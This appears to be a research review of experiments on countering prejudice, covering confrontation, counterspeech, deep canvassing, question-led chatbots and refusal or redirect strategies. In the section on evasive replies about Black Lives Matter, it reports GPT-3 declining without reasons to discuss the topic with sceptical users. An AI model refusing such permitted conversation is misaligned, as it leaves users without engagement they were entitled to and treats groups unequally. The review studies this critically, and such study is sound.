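In the first experiment, 103 non-black students at the University of Toronto read one of two brochures or only a definition of prejudice. One brochure emphasised choice and explained why reducing prejudice is worthwhile. The other urged students to combat prejudice and comply with social norms. All the students then answered a questionnaire about racism, which covers opinions such as whether black people demand too much. Compared with students who read only the definition, those who read the first brochure scored as less prejudiced and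 those who read the second scored as more prejudiced.

The second experiment used subtler methods with 109 students. One group agreed or disagreed with statements about enjoying diversity, then wrote about why being unprejudiced was satisfying and important to them. Another responded to statements about shame, guilt and disapproval, and wrote about their obligation to be unprejudiced. A neutral group answered unrelated questions. The average score on the racism questionnaire was 3.71 in the first group, 4.43 in the obligation group and 4.04 in the neutral group. The obligation group also showed more bias than the neutral group on a test of how quickly people associate black and white faces with good and bad words.

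The rise from 4.04 to 4.43 is about 0.7 standard deviations, a surprisingly large effect for a few minutes of writing. But each group had about 36 people, so the estimate is very uncertain. The other two backfire results, from the first brochure experiment and the speeded test, only narrowly reached statistical significance.

Legault and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete. They proposed that pressure weakens people's own motivation to be unprejudiced, but in the first experiment, motivation was almost identical among students who read the controlling brochure and students who read neither brochure. The researchers concluded that pressure must also provoke defiance directly.

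In *When Good Intentions Alienate*, Inzlicht (2025) wrote that he knew of no replication and called the results provisional because the samples were small. He also recalled that the team had expected the controlling brochure to help, though less than the other one, and that the backfire surprised them. The 2011 paper presents the backfire as predicted. If Inzlicht remembers correctly, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a borderline result is more convincing when researchers predict it in advance. The second experiment would then be the only real test of the prediction.

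Related studies offer stronger support for explaining instead of pressuring people than for the claim that pressure backfires. *Empathy is the key to effective anti-racist messaging, new study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports two experiments in which messages about empathy for the targets of racism worked better than messages about norms, personal bias or racial justice. That the other messages were less effective doesn't mean they did harm. In the experiment by Rabb and colleagues, which had a much larger sample, the label-only condition slightly reduced belief in antisemitic theories.

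The apparent backfire can be reconciled with the successes of confrontation. Legault and colleagues pressed a general demand on people who had done nothing wrong, while a confrontation responds to something the person has just said. A chatbot that condemns the running example is closer to a confrontation. But if it went on to say "You must stop thinking like this", it would add the kind of pressure that the controlling brochure contained. If it lectured someone who had only asked a question about immigration, it would be even closer to that brochure.

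### Replies to hateful posts

On social media, researchers can reply to people who have posted hateful messages unprompted and then track what they post next. These people never agreed to take part in a study, so they resemble the users of a public chatbot more than student volunteers do. These experiments also measure behaviour rather than answers on a questionnaire.

Kevin Munger reported an early experiment of this kind in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2017). He identified white men on Twitter who had harassed other users with an anti-black slur, and replied to them with a reminder that such language hurts real people. He used accounts that appeared to belong to either a white man or a black man and had either many followers or few. The men used the slur significantly less after replies from the accounts that appeared to belong to a white man and had many followers.

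The rebuke therefore had a clear effect only when it came from someone who looked like a respected member of the men's own group. In the laboratory, Czopp and colleagues had found that the objector's race made no difference. The results may differ because men who harass strangers probably care less about strangers' opinions than students in a laboratory do. A chatbot can't claim to be a respected member of the user's group without deceiving the user.

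In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment* (2021), Hangartner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to receive a reply that appealed to empathy, a humorous reply, a warning about the consequences of such posts, or no reply. The empathy messages increased deletion of hateful posts by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new ones over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect. The effects of empathy were small, but each user in the treatment groups received only one short, unsolicited reply.

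*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) reports a larger experiment on 2,664 users who had posted hateful content on X (formerly Twitter). Some users received a generic message, others received one that a language model had written in response to their post, and a control group received nothing. Each message either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. The generic warning reduced later hateful posting, but the language model's replies did not help and may have increased toxicity.

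Hangartner and colleagues found that warnings had no consistent effect, but in the later experiment a generic warning was the message that worked. Differences in the messages or changes to the platform may explain this. It could also plausibly be chance, because the effects are small and each experiment compared several messages on several outcomes. Neither result is a good reason to prefer empathy to warnings, or warnings to empathy, in a chatbot.

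The failure of tailoring is more surprising, since tailored arguments were so effective in the debunking experiments. But those participants had agreed to a conversation, and the researchers measured their beliefs. On X, the researchers measured what users posted after receiving an uninvited public reply. A detailed reply may prompt users to defend the original message in front of their followers, and every defence could count as another toxic post. A user might even become less sure of the belief while posting more about it.

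Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) looked for better ways to tailor counterspeech in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They used LLaMA2-13B, a small and now old model, to answer toxic comments from political communities on Reddit. They compared 36 setups, some of which gave the model the preceding messages, the user's earlier comments or a summary of the user's interests and style. Paid participants then rated the replies.

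The volunteers found replies more suitable and persuasive when the model had both the conversation and the user's earlier comments. Many other kinds of tailoring did not improve the replies, and some made them worse. But the volunteers had not written the toxic comments themselves, and a reply that seems persuasive to an onlooker can still infuriate the person it is meant for.

The same limit applies to *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, in which Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 108 hateful claims that, like the one in the running example, also contained or implied a factual error. Jews were one of the six groups attacked. The model wrote three kinds of answer to each claim. The first followed fact-checkers' guidelines, which call for precise, unemotional language. The second followed campaigning organisations' guidelines,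 which advise writers to criticise the message instead of the person, acknowledge the fears behind it and avoid words such as "fascist". The third combined the two.

Twenty-three professional fact-checkers and campaigners revised the replies, leaving about 40 per cent unchanged. In ratings of the revised versions, the combined approach corrected errors as well as the fact-checkers' approach, and was about as good as the campaigners' at countering stereotypes and showing empathy. A chatbot could therefore address a user's false claim and their fears in the same reply without losing accuracy. Martone and colleagues also cite earlier findings that language models by default tend to denounce hateful statements in general terms without addressing their content.

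*Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a survey of the field, called for researchers to test automated counterspeech "in-the-wild". Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel later did so, and their results show why high ratings from volunteers are not enough to justify using a system on real users.

### People who watch

Public counterspeech is partly for the benefit of onlookers. They can learn from a rebuke that a group doesn't tolerate prejudice, even if the person rebuked ignores it. PsyPost's *Confronting workplace prejudice can reset social norms* describes research that had 342 people observe a biased remark at work and tested whether a colleague's objection changed what they thought was acceptable there.

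In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a bot that objects to hate speech. They built a copy of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu and showed 52 young people, nearly all students, hateful posts about gender, race, region or occupation. The participants all used online communities regularly and opposed hate speech, but usually kept quiet about it. After each post, they saw a reply from "Civilbot", which the site labelled as an official bot. GPT-5 had written the replies in eight styles, and every participant saw each style once.

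Participants gave Civilbot 3.33 on a five-point scale for credibility but 2.84 for the strength of its reasons. Many thought its arguments were shallow or formulaic. Participants rated replies that used facts and reasoning more highly than replies that denounced the speaker or expressed support for the targets. This advantage was clear when the tone was friendly but not significant when the tone was sarcastic or hostile.

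Some participants found moral support from a machine absurd. One said that a statement of solidarity means something from a real person but changes nothing when a robot types it. Others found the bot's disapproval reassuring, or thought it carried more weight than an ordinary user's because people regard machines as objective. When a post expressed an opinion without much hostility, a rebuttal could seem like an attack on the post's author.

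Civilbot made participants only slightly more confident about challenging hate and more willing to join in. Interviews suggested that this average combined opposite reactions. A good reply encouraged some participants, while others decided that the bot had done the job for them. A bad reply made some give up and prompted others to correct it.

The study by Wang and colleagues can't show whether engagement legitimises hate, because its participants already opposed hate, none of them saw the posts with a refusal or without a reply, and the sample was small. Still, participants rated moralising replies poorly, which suggests that a published screenshot of a chatbot's condemnation might not impress onlookers much more than the user.

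### A rebuke from a machine in private

A user who types the running example into a chatbot has no followers watching, and so no reputation to protect by defending the theory. This may make a tailored rebuttal safer than it is on X. But if condemnation works by making people worry about what others think, it may lose much of its force in a private chat.

The similar results for public and private confrontation are encouraging on this point, but even a private confrontation between people involves someone who can disapprove. Guilt seems to account for much of the lasting effect, and people may not feel guilty in front of software. The different reactions to Civilbot suggest that some users would dismiss a machine's disapproval and others would take it seriously. A trial of a voice assistant that rebuked its users tested reactions to a machine more directly.

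A chatbot could report other people's disapproval instead of expressing its own, for example by saying that most people reject the theory, but it would need evidence for that claim. Belief in antisemitic theories was common in the survey by Rabb and colleagues, so a chatbot that said hardly anyone believes such things would mislead the user. An accurate figure might even reassure the user that many people agree with them.

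A chatbot user who resents the rebuke can also end the conversation. Trust may make this less likely. *The Role of Trust in Reducing Confrontation-Related Social Costs* found that people reacted less negatively to a confronter if the two had done a trust-building exercise together. Someone who has used a chatbot for months might therefore tolerate a rebuke that would drive a new user away.

An experiment on condemnation by a chatbot would have to follow up everyone who received it, including those who left at once. Hangartner and colleagues did something similar by analysing all users assigned to a message, whether or not it reached them. It would also help to ask participants about the belief weeks later, in an anonymous survey with no visible link to the chatbot, so that people who had only learned what not to type would have less reason to hide their views.

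## Experiments on listening and asking questions

In deep canvassing, canvassers go door to door, listen to hostile remarks about a group without criticising them, and exchange personal stories with the people they meet. The method depends on withholding the social disapproval that a rebuke relies on.

In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) theorize that giving up a view can threaten people's self-image, because they have to admit a mistake and may feel manipulated, and that condemnation increases the threat. They expect a story to meet less resistance than an argument, because people are less likely to see it as an attempt to persuade them and it is harder to contradict. A voter who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs, but has no such ready reply to an account of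 someone's life.

### What happens at the door

In the first successful trial, canvassers in Miami talked to voters about transgender people. The conversations took about ten minutes and went roughly as follows:

1. The canvasser knocked unannounced, said that the voter might have to decide on a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, and asked for the voter's view and reasons.
2. The canvasser showed a video with arguments on both sides.
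3. The canvasser told a story about a transgender person and asked about a time when others had judged the voter for being different.
4. The canvasser encouraged the voter to see that experience as a window on what transgender people go through.
5. The canvasser asked whether the conversation had changed the voter's mind, and how.

Canvassers don't pretend to be neutral. In later trials they also corrected common misconceptions and explained their own position, though only after the stories, so the successful conversations included facts and arguments too.

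### The trials

An early study of the method, published in *Science* in 2014, reported that a short conversation could lastingly change people's opinions about gay marriage, but the journal retracted it within months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had found problems with the study when they tried to repeat it, and the study's first author admitted falsifying some of the details.

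Broockman and Kalla then ran the Miami trial, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). They invited 68,378 registered voters to take an online survey seemingly unrelated to canvassing. 1,825 people replied, and the researchers randomly assigned their households to a conversation about either transgender people or recycling. Canvassers reached 501 of them, who then received further surveys for three months. Each survey included dozens of unrelated questions so that people wouldn't connect it with the visit and give the answers they thought the canvasser wanted.

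Favourability towards transgender people rose by about 10 points out of 100, compared with a rise of 8.5 points in Americans' favourability towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted at least three months, and both transgender and non-transgender canvassers produced it.

The conversations had no effect on support for the anti-discrimination law in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the question. In the next survey, the canvassed group was 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. Broockman and Kalla had put their reasoning on record before that survey went out, which reduces the concern that they changed the question to get a better result.

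The 2019 paper reports three more trials, in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters. None of the organisations that ran the trials had done this kind of canvassing before. The table gives the average effect on attitudes and policy views among everyone who answered the door or the phone, including people who soon ended the conversation.

| Subject and type of conversation | Average length (minutes) | Effect (d) | Last survey |
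|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | 10 | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Unauthorised immigrants, stories and arguments | 11 | 0.08 | About 4.5 months |
| Unauthorised immigrants, arguments only | 5 | 0.02 (not significant) | About 4.5 months |
| Transgender people, personal stories and a video story | 10.5 | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, video story only | 7.7 | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, personal stories by phone | 6.6 | 0.04 | 1 month |

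The main evidence that arguments alone achieve little comes from the immigration trial, which took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. Canvassers used two versions of a conversation. In both, they asked for the voter's view, corrected misconceptions and made the case for more welcoming policies. In the longer version, they also talked about immigrants they knew and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. Voters who had the longer conversation strongly supported 33 per cent of the policies they were asked about, on average, compared with 29 per cent in a control group.

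The longer version may have worked better just because it took twice as long. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations did no better in the trial with the video story, and that filling the time with extra arguments would have introduced another difference. Their answer is reasonable, but the trial can't separate the effect of hearing a story from the effect of telling one to a sympathetic listener. The evidence of lasting change is also weaker for prejudice than for policy views. In the final survey, the effect on prejudice was 0.05 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

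### Which stories matter

The 2016 trial with the video story helps separate the effect of telling a story from that of hearing one. Some voters only watched and discussed a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet, until other customers stepped in. Few of these voters told their own stories, yet the effect was about as large as when voters and canvassers also exchanged personal stories. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

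Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, tested this more directly with three field studies and a survey experiment. They distinguished three strategies: hearing about the experience of someone in the group (which they call perspective-getting), recalling a similar experience of one's own, and telling a story about a member of the group. Conversations that used only perspective-getting had a lasting effect in reducing prejudice, and leaving out the other two strategies did not weaken it.

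The most important part of deep canvassing seems to be the stories the canvasser tells, and the questions may mainly help to get voters to listen. Deep canvassing may therefore be weaker evidence for having chatbots ask questions than it first appears. A chatbot also has no life of its own to tell stories about. In the running example, it could share a real person's published account of what the theory had done to their family, but inventing one would be deceptive.

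### Small effects and small studies

Small experiments on prejudice tend to report larger effects than big ones, so an effect of 0.08 may not be as weak as it looks beside many laboratory results. In *Prejudice Reduction*, Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2020) combined 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019 and found an average effect of 0.36, enough to raise a favourability rating of 40 to about 48. The average was 0.61 in the smallest studies, which had 25 or fewer people in the treatment group, and 0.19, or about 4 points of favourability, in the largest, which had 78 or more.

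This pattern suggests publication bias, in which journals and researchers are more likely to publish significant results than others. With 25 people in each of two groups, a result is significant only if the measured effect is at least about 0.57 standard deviations. If only significant results are published, small studies will report large effects even when the true effect is small. Paluck and colleagues extended the trend to a hypothetical study so large that chance would hardly affect it, and estimated that it would find almost no reduction in prejudice.

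That extrapolation is too pessimistic about canvassing, since large trials did find an effect. Still, it is a good reason to give more weight to a small effect measured in thousands of voters than to a large one measured in fifty students. The same caution applies to the small experiments by Legault and colleagues in which pressure seemed to backfire.

The research also has large gaps. Nearly two-thirds of the experiments in the review targeted college students, only 7 per cent of the outcomes measured were behaviours, and 76 per cent of the studies tested brief, cheap interventions whose long-term effects are unclear. A later review, which one of its authors describes in Monash Lens' *What really works to reduce prejudice in the real world?*, found only 69 interventions tested with randomised experiments in real-world settings.

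### Two ways of asking questions

Motivational interviewing and the Socratic method are the best-known procedures for changing minds through questions, and a chatbot could borrow from both.

The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing as a form of counselling, at first for people with drinking problems. Counsellors assume that clients have mixed feelings about changing and try to get them to voice their own reasons for it. The counsellor asks open questions, acknowledges the client's strengths and efforts, reflects back selected parts of what the client has said, and sums up from time to time. If a client says, "I enjoy a drink, but I was ashamed of how I spoke to my son", the counsellor reflects back the part about shame. A counsellor who wants to give information asks permission first, keeps it short, and then asks what the client makes of it.

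The direction of a question affects which reasons people give. A counsellor may ask a client how important it is to them to change, from 0 to 10. If the client says 4, asking "Why not 2?" draws out reasons to change, while asking "Why not 8?" draws out reasons not to.

The Socratic method tests whether a person's beliefs are consistent. In Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks someone for a claim, gets them to agree to other statements, and shows that these conflict with the claim. Euthyphro, for instance, says that a pious act is one the gods love. He also accepts that the gods disagree about which acts they love, so he has to admit that the same act could be both pious and impious.

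Both procedures have weaknesses when the belief is hateful. Motivational interviewing needs some ambivalence, and a user who is certain that Jews run the world may have none. Its clients have also usually come for help with a problem, whereas this user hasn't asked for help. The Socratic method can show that two beliefs conflict, but not which one to give up. A user who learns that the supposed conspirators keep attacking one another could drop the theory or decide that the attacks are staged.

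### A question-led reply to the running example

Suppose the chatbot says it thinks the theory is false and would like to ask some questions about it, starting with "What does this group actually do to control the media?" The user replies that the group decides which stories get covered. Such questions are meant to turn a vague suspicion into a claim that evidence could contradict. The danger is that the user will only rehearse the belief, adding details they had never put into words, and come away with a more elaborate version of it.

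The chatbot then asks how sure the user is, from 0 to 100. The user says 85, reasoning that so many people who run studios and news companies are Jewish. Using an approach from motivational interviewing, the chatbot asks, "What keeps you from saying 100?", which invites the user to describe doubts instead of defending the belief. The user admits to not knowing how the group would keep such a big secret. This question would not have worked with someone who answered 100, because they would have had no doubts to describe.

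The chatbot then questions the assumption behind the user's reason by asking, "If most of those people were Catholic, would that show a Catholic plot?" The user says no, because the Catholics would have to be working together. The user has now distinguished a shared background from a common plan without being told to. But another user might reply that Jews are different because they always stick together. That answer reveals a prejudice underlying the theory, and further questions about media companies won't address it.

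A chatbot can make the theory testable by asking, "What would you expect to see if they were working together, and what if they were competing?" The user might answer that partners would protect each other and competitors would attack each other. If the user says instead that the competition is only for show, the chatbot can ask whether anything would count against the theory. Some people will see the problem, but others will take the lack of any possible counter-evidence as a sign of how clever the plot is.

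Finally, the chatbot asks for an example of one of these companies attacking another, and the user can't think of any. The chatbot must now supply some or leave the user thinking there are none, because questions alone can only draw on what the user already knows. People who believe a conspiracy theory have often read a lot in its favour and very little against it.

This user is also unusually patient. Many people would resent being asked five questions about one remark, and simply asking "why" failed in a trial of a voice assistant.

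### Tests of question-led chatbots

Socratic questioning is mostly untested on prejudice. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people with hateful beliefs to either a chatbot that questions them or one that gives them evidence.

The nearest comparison is the refugee experiment by Bashardoust and colleagues, in which a chatbot that interviewed people did not clearly do better or worse than one that answered their concerns with facts. The interviewing chatbot didn't test people's reasoning, so its method was closer to motivational interviewing than to Socratic questioning.

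*Taming Toxic Talk* studied people who had posted toxic comments of their own accord, which makes them more like the user in the running example. They were willing to talk to a chatbot about it, and careful design could lead to introspective conversations. But the quantitative results were less encouraging than the transcripts, and the researchers called the overall results mixed. A thoughtful conversation is therefore weak evidence that the person will behave differently afterwards.

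Research on other contested beliefs also leaves the question open. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) describes a chatbot that uses Socratic questions to teach people to recognise bad arguments. The researchers asked people to compare two chatbots, for example on which challenged their assumptions more and which asked more explicitly for evidence. These ratings can show that a chatbot behaves Socratically, but not that it changed anyone's beliefs.

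Before the debunking conversations in *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked people to explain the evidence for a conspiracy theory they believed. Most people rated their belief after explaining it, but one group rated it before. If explaining had strengthened the belief, that group's belief would have fallen less from the first rating to the last, and if explaining had exposed gaps in it, it would have fallen more. The researchers found no substantial difference between the groups. Writing down one's reasons once therefore doesn't seem to strengthen or weaken a belief much, though a series of probing questions might.

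A chatbot might ask questions in the hope that people will find their own arguments more convincing than a machine's. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) tested a version of this idea. Some people argued against their own opinion while an AI argued for it, and others defended their opinion while the AI argued against it. Only the second group softened their views, and they also came to see their opponents more favourably. The researchers suspect that hearing a knowledgeable AI support their real opinion discouraged people in the first group from reconsidering it. The result is evidence against having a chatbot argue for a user's belief, but less can be inferred from it about a chatbot that only asks questions.

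Another hope is that people who learn to question one belief will go on to question others. Evidence-led chatbots don't seem to teach this. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in false claims but didn't make people better at spotting them on their own. A question-led chatbot might do better, and would be worth testing even if it changed the original belief less.

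*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot that opposed people's views shifted their opinions more than two other kinds of chatbot did, even though people trusted it less and thought it communicated worse.

### Why canvassers and chatbots get different results

In canvassing trials, arguments had almost no effect without stories, while in debunking trials, a chatbot had little effect without facts. Both results can be right, largely because the trials measured different outcomes.

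Adida, Lo and colleagues compared facts and stories in *When hearts meet minds* (2025). They looked for a fact about refugees that most Americans got wrong and that was related to their attitudes, and chose the security checks refugees undergo before admission, which usually take 18 to 24 months. They then randomly assigned 9,407 Americans to read about these checks, a story about Abdi, a Muslim refugee from Somalia, the story with the facts included, or nothing.

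| What people read | Knowing how long checks take | Warmth towards refugees | Support for admitting more | Willingness to write to the White House in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Up 50 percentage points | No change | Possibly down | No change |
| Story | No change | Up 6 points | Up | Up |
| Story with facts | Up | Up | Up | Up |

The facts corrected the mistaken belief but didn't change feelings, and the story did the reverse. Including both changed both, though neither made the other more effective. The apparent backfire on policy was statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and it disappeared when the facts were part of the story. All measurements were taken right after the reading, so the experiment doesn't show which effects last.

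Rabb and colleagues found a similar split with antisemitic theories. Belief in them fell sharply while average favourability towards Jews hardly moved, although it did rise among people who had disliked Jews. Facts may change feelings when the dislike rests partly on the false claim. Probably few people dislike refugees because they think the checks take nine months instead of two years. Adida and colleagues had found that people held a more threatening false belief, that refugees commit almost a third of domestic terrorism, when the true figure is close to zero. They didn't correct it, partly because they thought people might dismiss so extreme a correction, but they accept that correcting it might have had a stronger effect.

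The two kinds of trial also used very different arguments, and neither line of research has tested the other's method at its best. Canvassers had a few minutes and standard talking points, while the debunking chatbot could answer the reasons the believer had just given with specific facts. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be about as persuasive as the chatbot if they could supply comparable evidence. The chatbot that had to argue without facts was a poor imitation of a canvasser who listens and shares a true story.

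Another possible reason is that people react differently to machines. Jeboda and colleagues cite research in which people felt less judged by a computer than by a person. If so, people may already feel some of the safety with a chatbot that a canvasser has to create by listening. Work on political hostility fits this idea. Lira Luttges and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which political opponents grew less hostile after telling each other about their perfect day, but not after debating their disagreements. In their own study with chatbots, people who found the conversation informative warmed most to the other party, while finding the chatbot empathetic made no significant difference, though the gap between those two results could be due to chance. Reactions to machines also can't explain much of the debunking effect, because Boissin and colleagues found a similar effect when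 people thought they were talking to a human expert.

Study design explains part of the difference between the effect of the first debunking chatbot, around 1, and that of canvassers, less than 0.2. The debunking experiments admitted only people who held the belief and measured the change minutes later, in the same session. The canvassing trials included people who already supported the group, counted those who soon closed the door, and measured attitudes days or months later in a survey that seemed unrelated. A chatbot would almost certainly have a smaller effect under those conditions.

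A fair comparison would randomly assign people who hold a hateful false belief to receive tailored evidence, a true story, questions, or evidence combined with a story. Researchers would then measure their beliefs, feelings and behaviour for months in separate surveys. To have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.1 standard deviations, the study would need about 1,600 people in each group, which is expensive for door-to-door canvassing but easily feasible for chatbot research.

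Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that even if listening works best, it may conflict with the social norms that discourage people from expressing prejudice. A canvasser who lets a hostile remark pass may make the voter more willing to reconsider, but if everyone did the same, people would have less reason to keep such remarks to themselves. With a chatbot, a user may also take "Thanks for telling me that" as agreement. The chatbot can reduce that risk by saying early on that it thinks the belief is false, without criticising the user for holding it. Canvassers usually wait until after the stories to make their own case, so the canvassing trials don't show whether disagreeing early would make people less willing to listen.

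## Experiments on refusal and changing the subject

Listening and arguing both keep the conversation on the user's belief, while refusing drops the subject and redirecting changes it. Researchers have mostly measured how people behave after a refusal or redirect, or how satisfied they are, and have seldom asked what they still believe.

### The Alexa trial

*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) reports the main randomised test, which ran on a voice assistant in the summer of 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The test used a bot that the researchers' team had built for the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition. Anyone with an Alexa device could say "let's chat", and Amazon would connect them to one of the competing bots. The people in the trial were therefore abusing the bot of their own accord,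 not because a researcher had told them to.

The researchers collected about 6,000 conversations and picked out the 500 most common overtly offensive remarks. When a user later made one of these remarks or ended a sentence with one, the bot selected a type of reply and used it for the rest of the conversation. Over three months it had 13,276 conversations with offensive users, and the published comparison of replies covers 11,474 of them.

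| Reply | What the bot might say | Re-offence rate | Average turns before the next offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking why | "Why did you say that?" | 95.2% | 1.1 |
| Asking why, with the user's name | The same, ending with "Peter" | 94.7% | 1.3 |
| Refusal with the user's name | "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter." | 93.8% | 1.0 |
| Refusal | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 91.8% | 1.0 |
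| Rebuke with redirect | "That is a very suggestive thing to say", then a new topic | 47.1% | 6.8 |
| Refusal with redirect | A refusal, then a question about music | 46.6% | 7.3 |
| Empathy with redirect | "Sorry to disappoint", then a new topic | 43.2% | 6.7 |
| Refusal with name and redirect | A refusal with the name, then a question about music | 40.6% | 8.6 |

Adding a redirect to a plain refusal halved the re-offence rate, and its effect was probably even larger. The few people who did not offend again after a plain refusal stopped talking after about one turn, while those who did not offend again after a redirect continued for 13.5 turns on average and so had many more chances to say something offensive.

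After a plain refusal, more than nine in ten users tried again immediately. "I'd rather not talk about that" leaves users with only their own last remark to respond to, whereas a question about their favourite musician gives them something else to talk about.

Adding a rebuke to the redirect made no detectable difference. With samples of this size, the data are consistent with anything from a 3-point drop in the re-offence rate to a 4-point rise. Li and colleagues worried that, because Alexa has a female voice by default, simply changing the subject after sexual abuse could teach users that such abuse goes unnoticed in real life too. Their figures suggest that a bot can object before redirecting and still get nearly all the benefit of the redirect.

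The advantage of empathy was about 3.5 points. The researchers did not adjust this result for the number of comparisons and say it needs more data. The empathetic script is also a poor model for answering prejudice. In it, the bot said it would talk about the subject if it could, which was harmless enough in reply to a crude remark. But a user who had typed the running example could think the chatbot agreed and that its makers had silenced it.

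Using the person's name lowered the rate by another 6 points when the bot also changed the subject. Only people who had volunteered a name could receive that version, and they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

### What the trial leaves open

Li and colleagues advise that a bot should never ask users why they said something offensive, but the evidence for this is weaker than the table makes it look. They never paired the question with a redirect or tested the rebuke without one. The gap between 95 per cent for asking why and 47 per cent for the rebuke is therefore little help in comparing questions with rebukes, because most of it probably comes from the redirect. The fair comparison is between the question and the refusal without redirects, which differed by about 3 points.

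Part of even that difference could come from how the researchers counted offences. They treated any sentence containing an offensive phrase as a new offence, so a user who answered the question honestly and repeated the phrase while explaining it would count as offending again.

The question "Why did you say that?" also differs greatly from Socratic questioning. It asks about the person's motives instead of the claim, and the scripted bot did not then test the reasons that the user gave. The trial is therefore evidence only against a scripted bot asking that one question.

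The remarks also differ from the running example. More than half were sexual, and the bot reacted only to a list of overtly offensive phrases, so it would probably have missed the running example, which is polite. People who shout obscenities at a loudspeaker may only want to see what happens, and a chat about music might amuse them just as much. But changing the subject to music would presumably not alter someone's belief that a hidden group controls the media.

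The trial measured only what people said in the rest of one conversation. It did not measure their beliefs, their feelings towards any group, or how they spoke to anyone else, so it could not have detected whether any of these changed. It is strong evidence for using a redirect to stop a user from repeating abuse in the next ten minutes, but it gives no reason to think that the redirect would make anyone less prejudiced.

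The result also comes from an older kind of chatbot, which recognised fixed phrases and recited fixed lines. A current model can tell a slur from a question about a slur, give a reason for refusing, and suggest a related new subject. Research on newer models has mostly examined how refusing requests affects users' satisfaction or continued use.

### Ratings of replies to abuse

Before the Alexa trial, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked people which replies to abuse they thought were right. For *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, they tested systems including Alexa, Siri and some adult chatbots with 109 prompts based on real sexual harassment of bots. They sorted the 2,441 replies into types and had 472 online workers rate how acceptable each reply would be in a workplace.

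On a scale from 0 to 1, polite refusal scored highest (0.48), followed by silence (0.45). Telling the user off scored 0.42, while flirting and insulting the user back both scored 0.34. Telling the user off ranked eighth out of twelve types of reply to questions about the bot's gender or sexuality, but third among replies to sexualised insults. Raters seem to find it more fitting when the offence is plainer.

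In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) had each volunteer insult, threaten or swear at three chatbots in turn, and asked for their reactions. One bot avoided the abuse, one responded with empathy and one retaliated. Volunteers felt less anger and more guilt with the empathetic bot and rated it the most capable. They rated the avoiding bot the least appropriate and least competent.

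Guilt is a promising sign because it seems to account for much of the lasting effect when one person confronts another about prejudice. But these volunteers were following instructions, and guilt over an insult a researcher asked for may differ from guilt over one's own opinion. Cercas Curry and Rieser had already objected that the participants in an earlier study by Chin and Yi were not genuine abusers.

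The two studies seem to disagree about refusal, which ranked first in one and last in the other. Much of the difference may come from wording. Cercas Curry and Rieser distinguished polite refusal from dodging the question, as when a chatbot claims to be new and still working things out, and dodging ranked only ninth. Their raters also judged other people's conversations, and a refusal that looks dignified to an onlooker may seem feeble or annoying to the person receiving it.

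Neither kind of rating predicts what abusers will do. Onlookers rated polite refusal highest, but 92 per cent of offensive Alexa users offended again after a similar reply.

### Evasive replies about Black Lives Matter

In one study, GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, gave some people evasive replies when they expressed views that many would call prejudiced. *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, in which 3,290 people talked to the model in the winter of 2021–22. They discussed either climate change or Black Lives Matter, the movement against racism and police violence towards black people. The researchers compared the quarter of participants who supported the movement least with everyone else. People can doubt the movement without disliking black people, though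 the two attitudes may overlap.

The sceptics were more likely to get replies that expressed a preference without giving reasons. In a typical example, GPT-3 wrote that talking about the subject would not be a good idea, because "this is a matter we truly disagree on". On five-point scales, the sceptics were about half a point less satisfied than other participants and nearly a point less willing to continue the chat. Yet their support for the movement rose 0.12 points more than everyone else's on a scale from 1 to 5.

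The study can't show that evasion works even a little on people who resent it. Chen and colleagues did not assign replies at random or tell GPT-3 to be evasive, and there was no control group because every participant talked to the model. The sceptics also had, by definition, the lowest scores before the chat. Extreme scores usually drift back towards the average, which could by itself produce a gap of 0.12.

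On climate change, GPT-3 was more likely to give sceptics links to outside sources, and the corresponding gap was larger, at 0.20 points. This is consistent with evidence persuading better than evasion, but the same problem affects this figure, and the topics are too different to compare closely. The finding about satisfaction is more reliable. People whose views the model did not share were much less willing to talk to it again.

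### How users take a refusal

Later studies have looked more closely at how refusals are worded. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of turning down a request. Brief refusals with no explanation frustrated people more than informative ones did, and people considered the brief ones less useful, appropriate and relevant.

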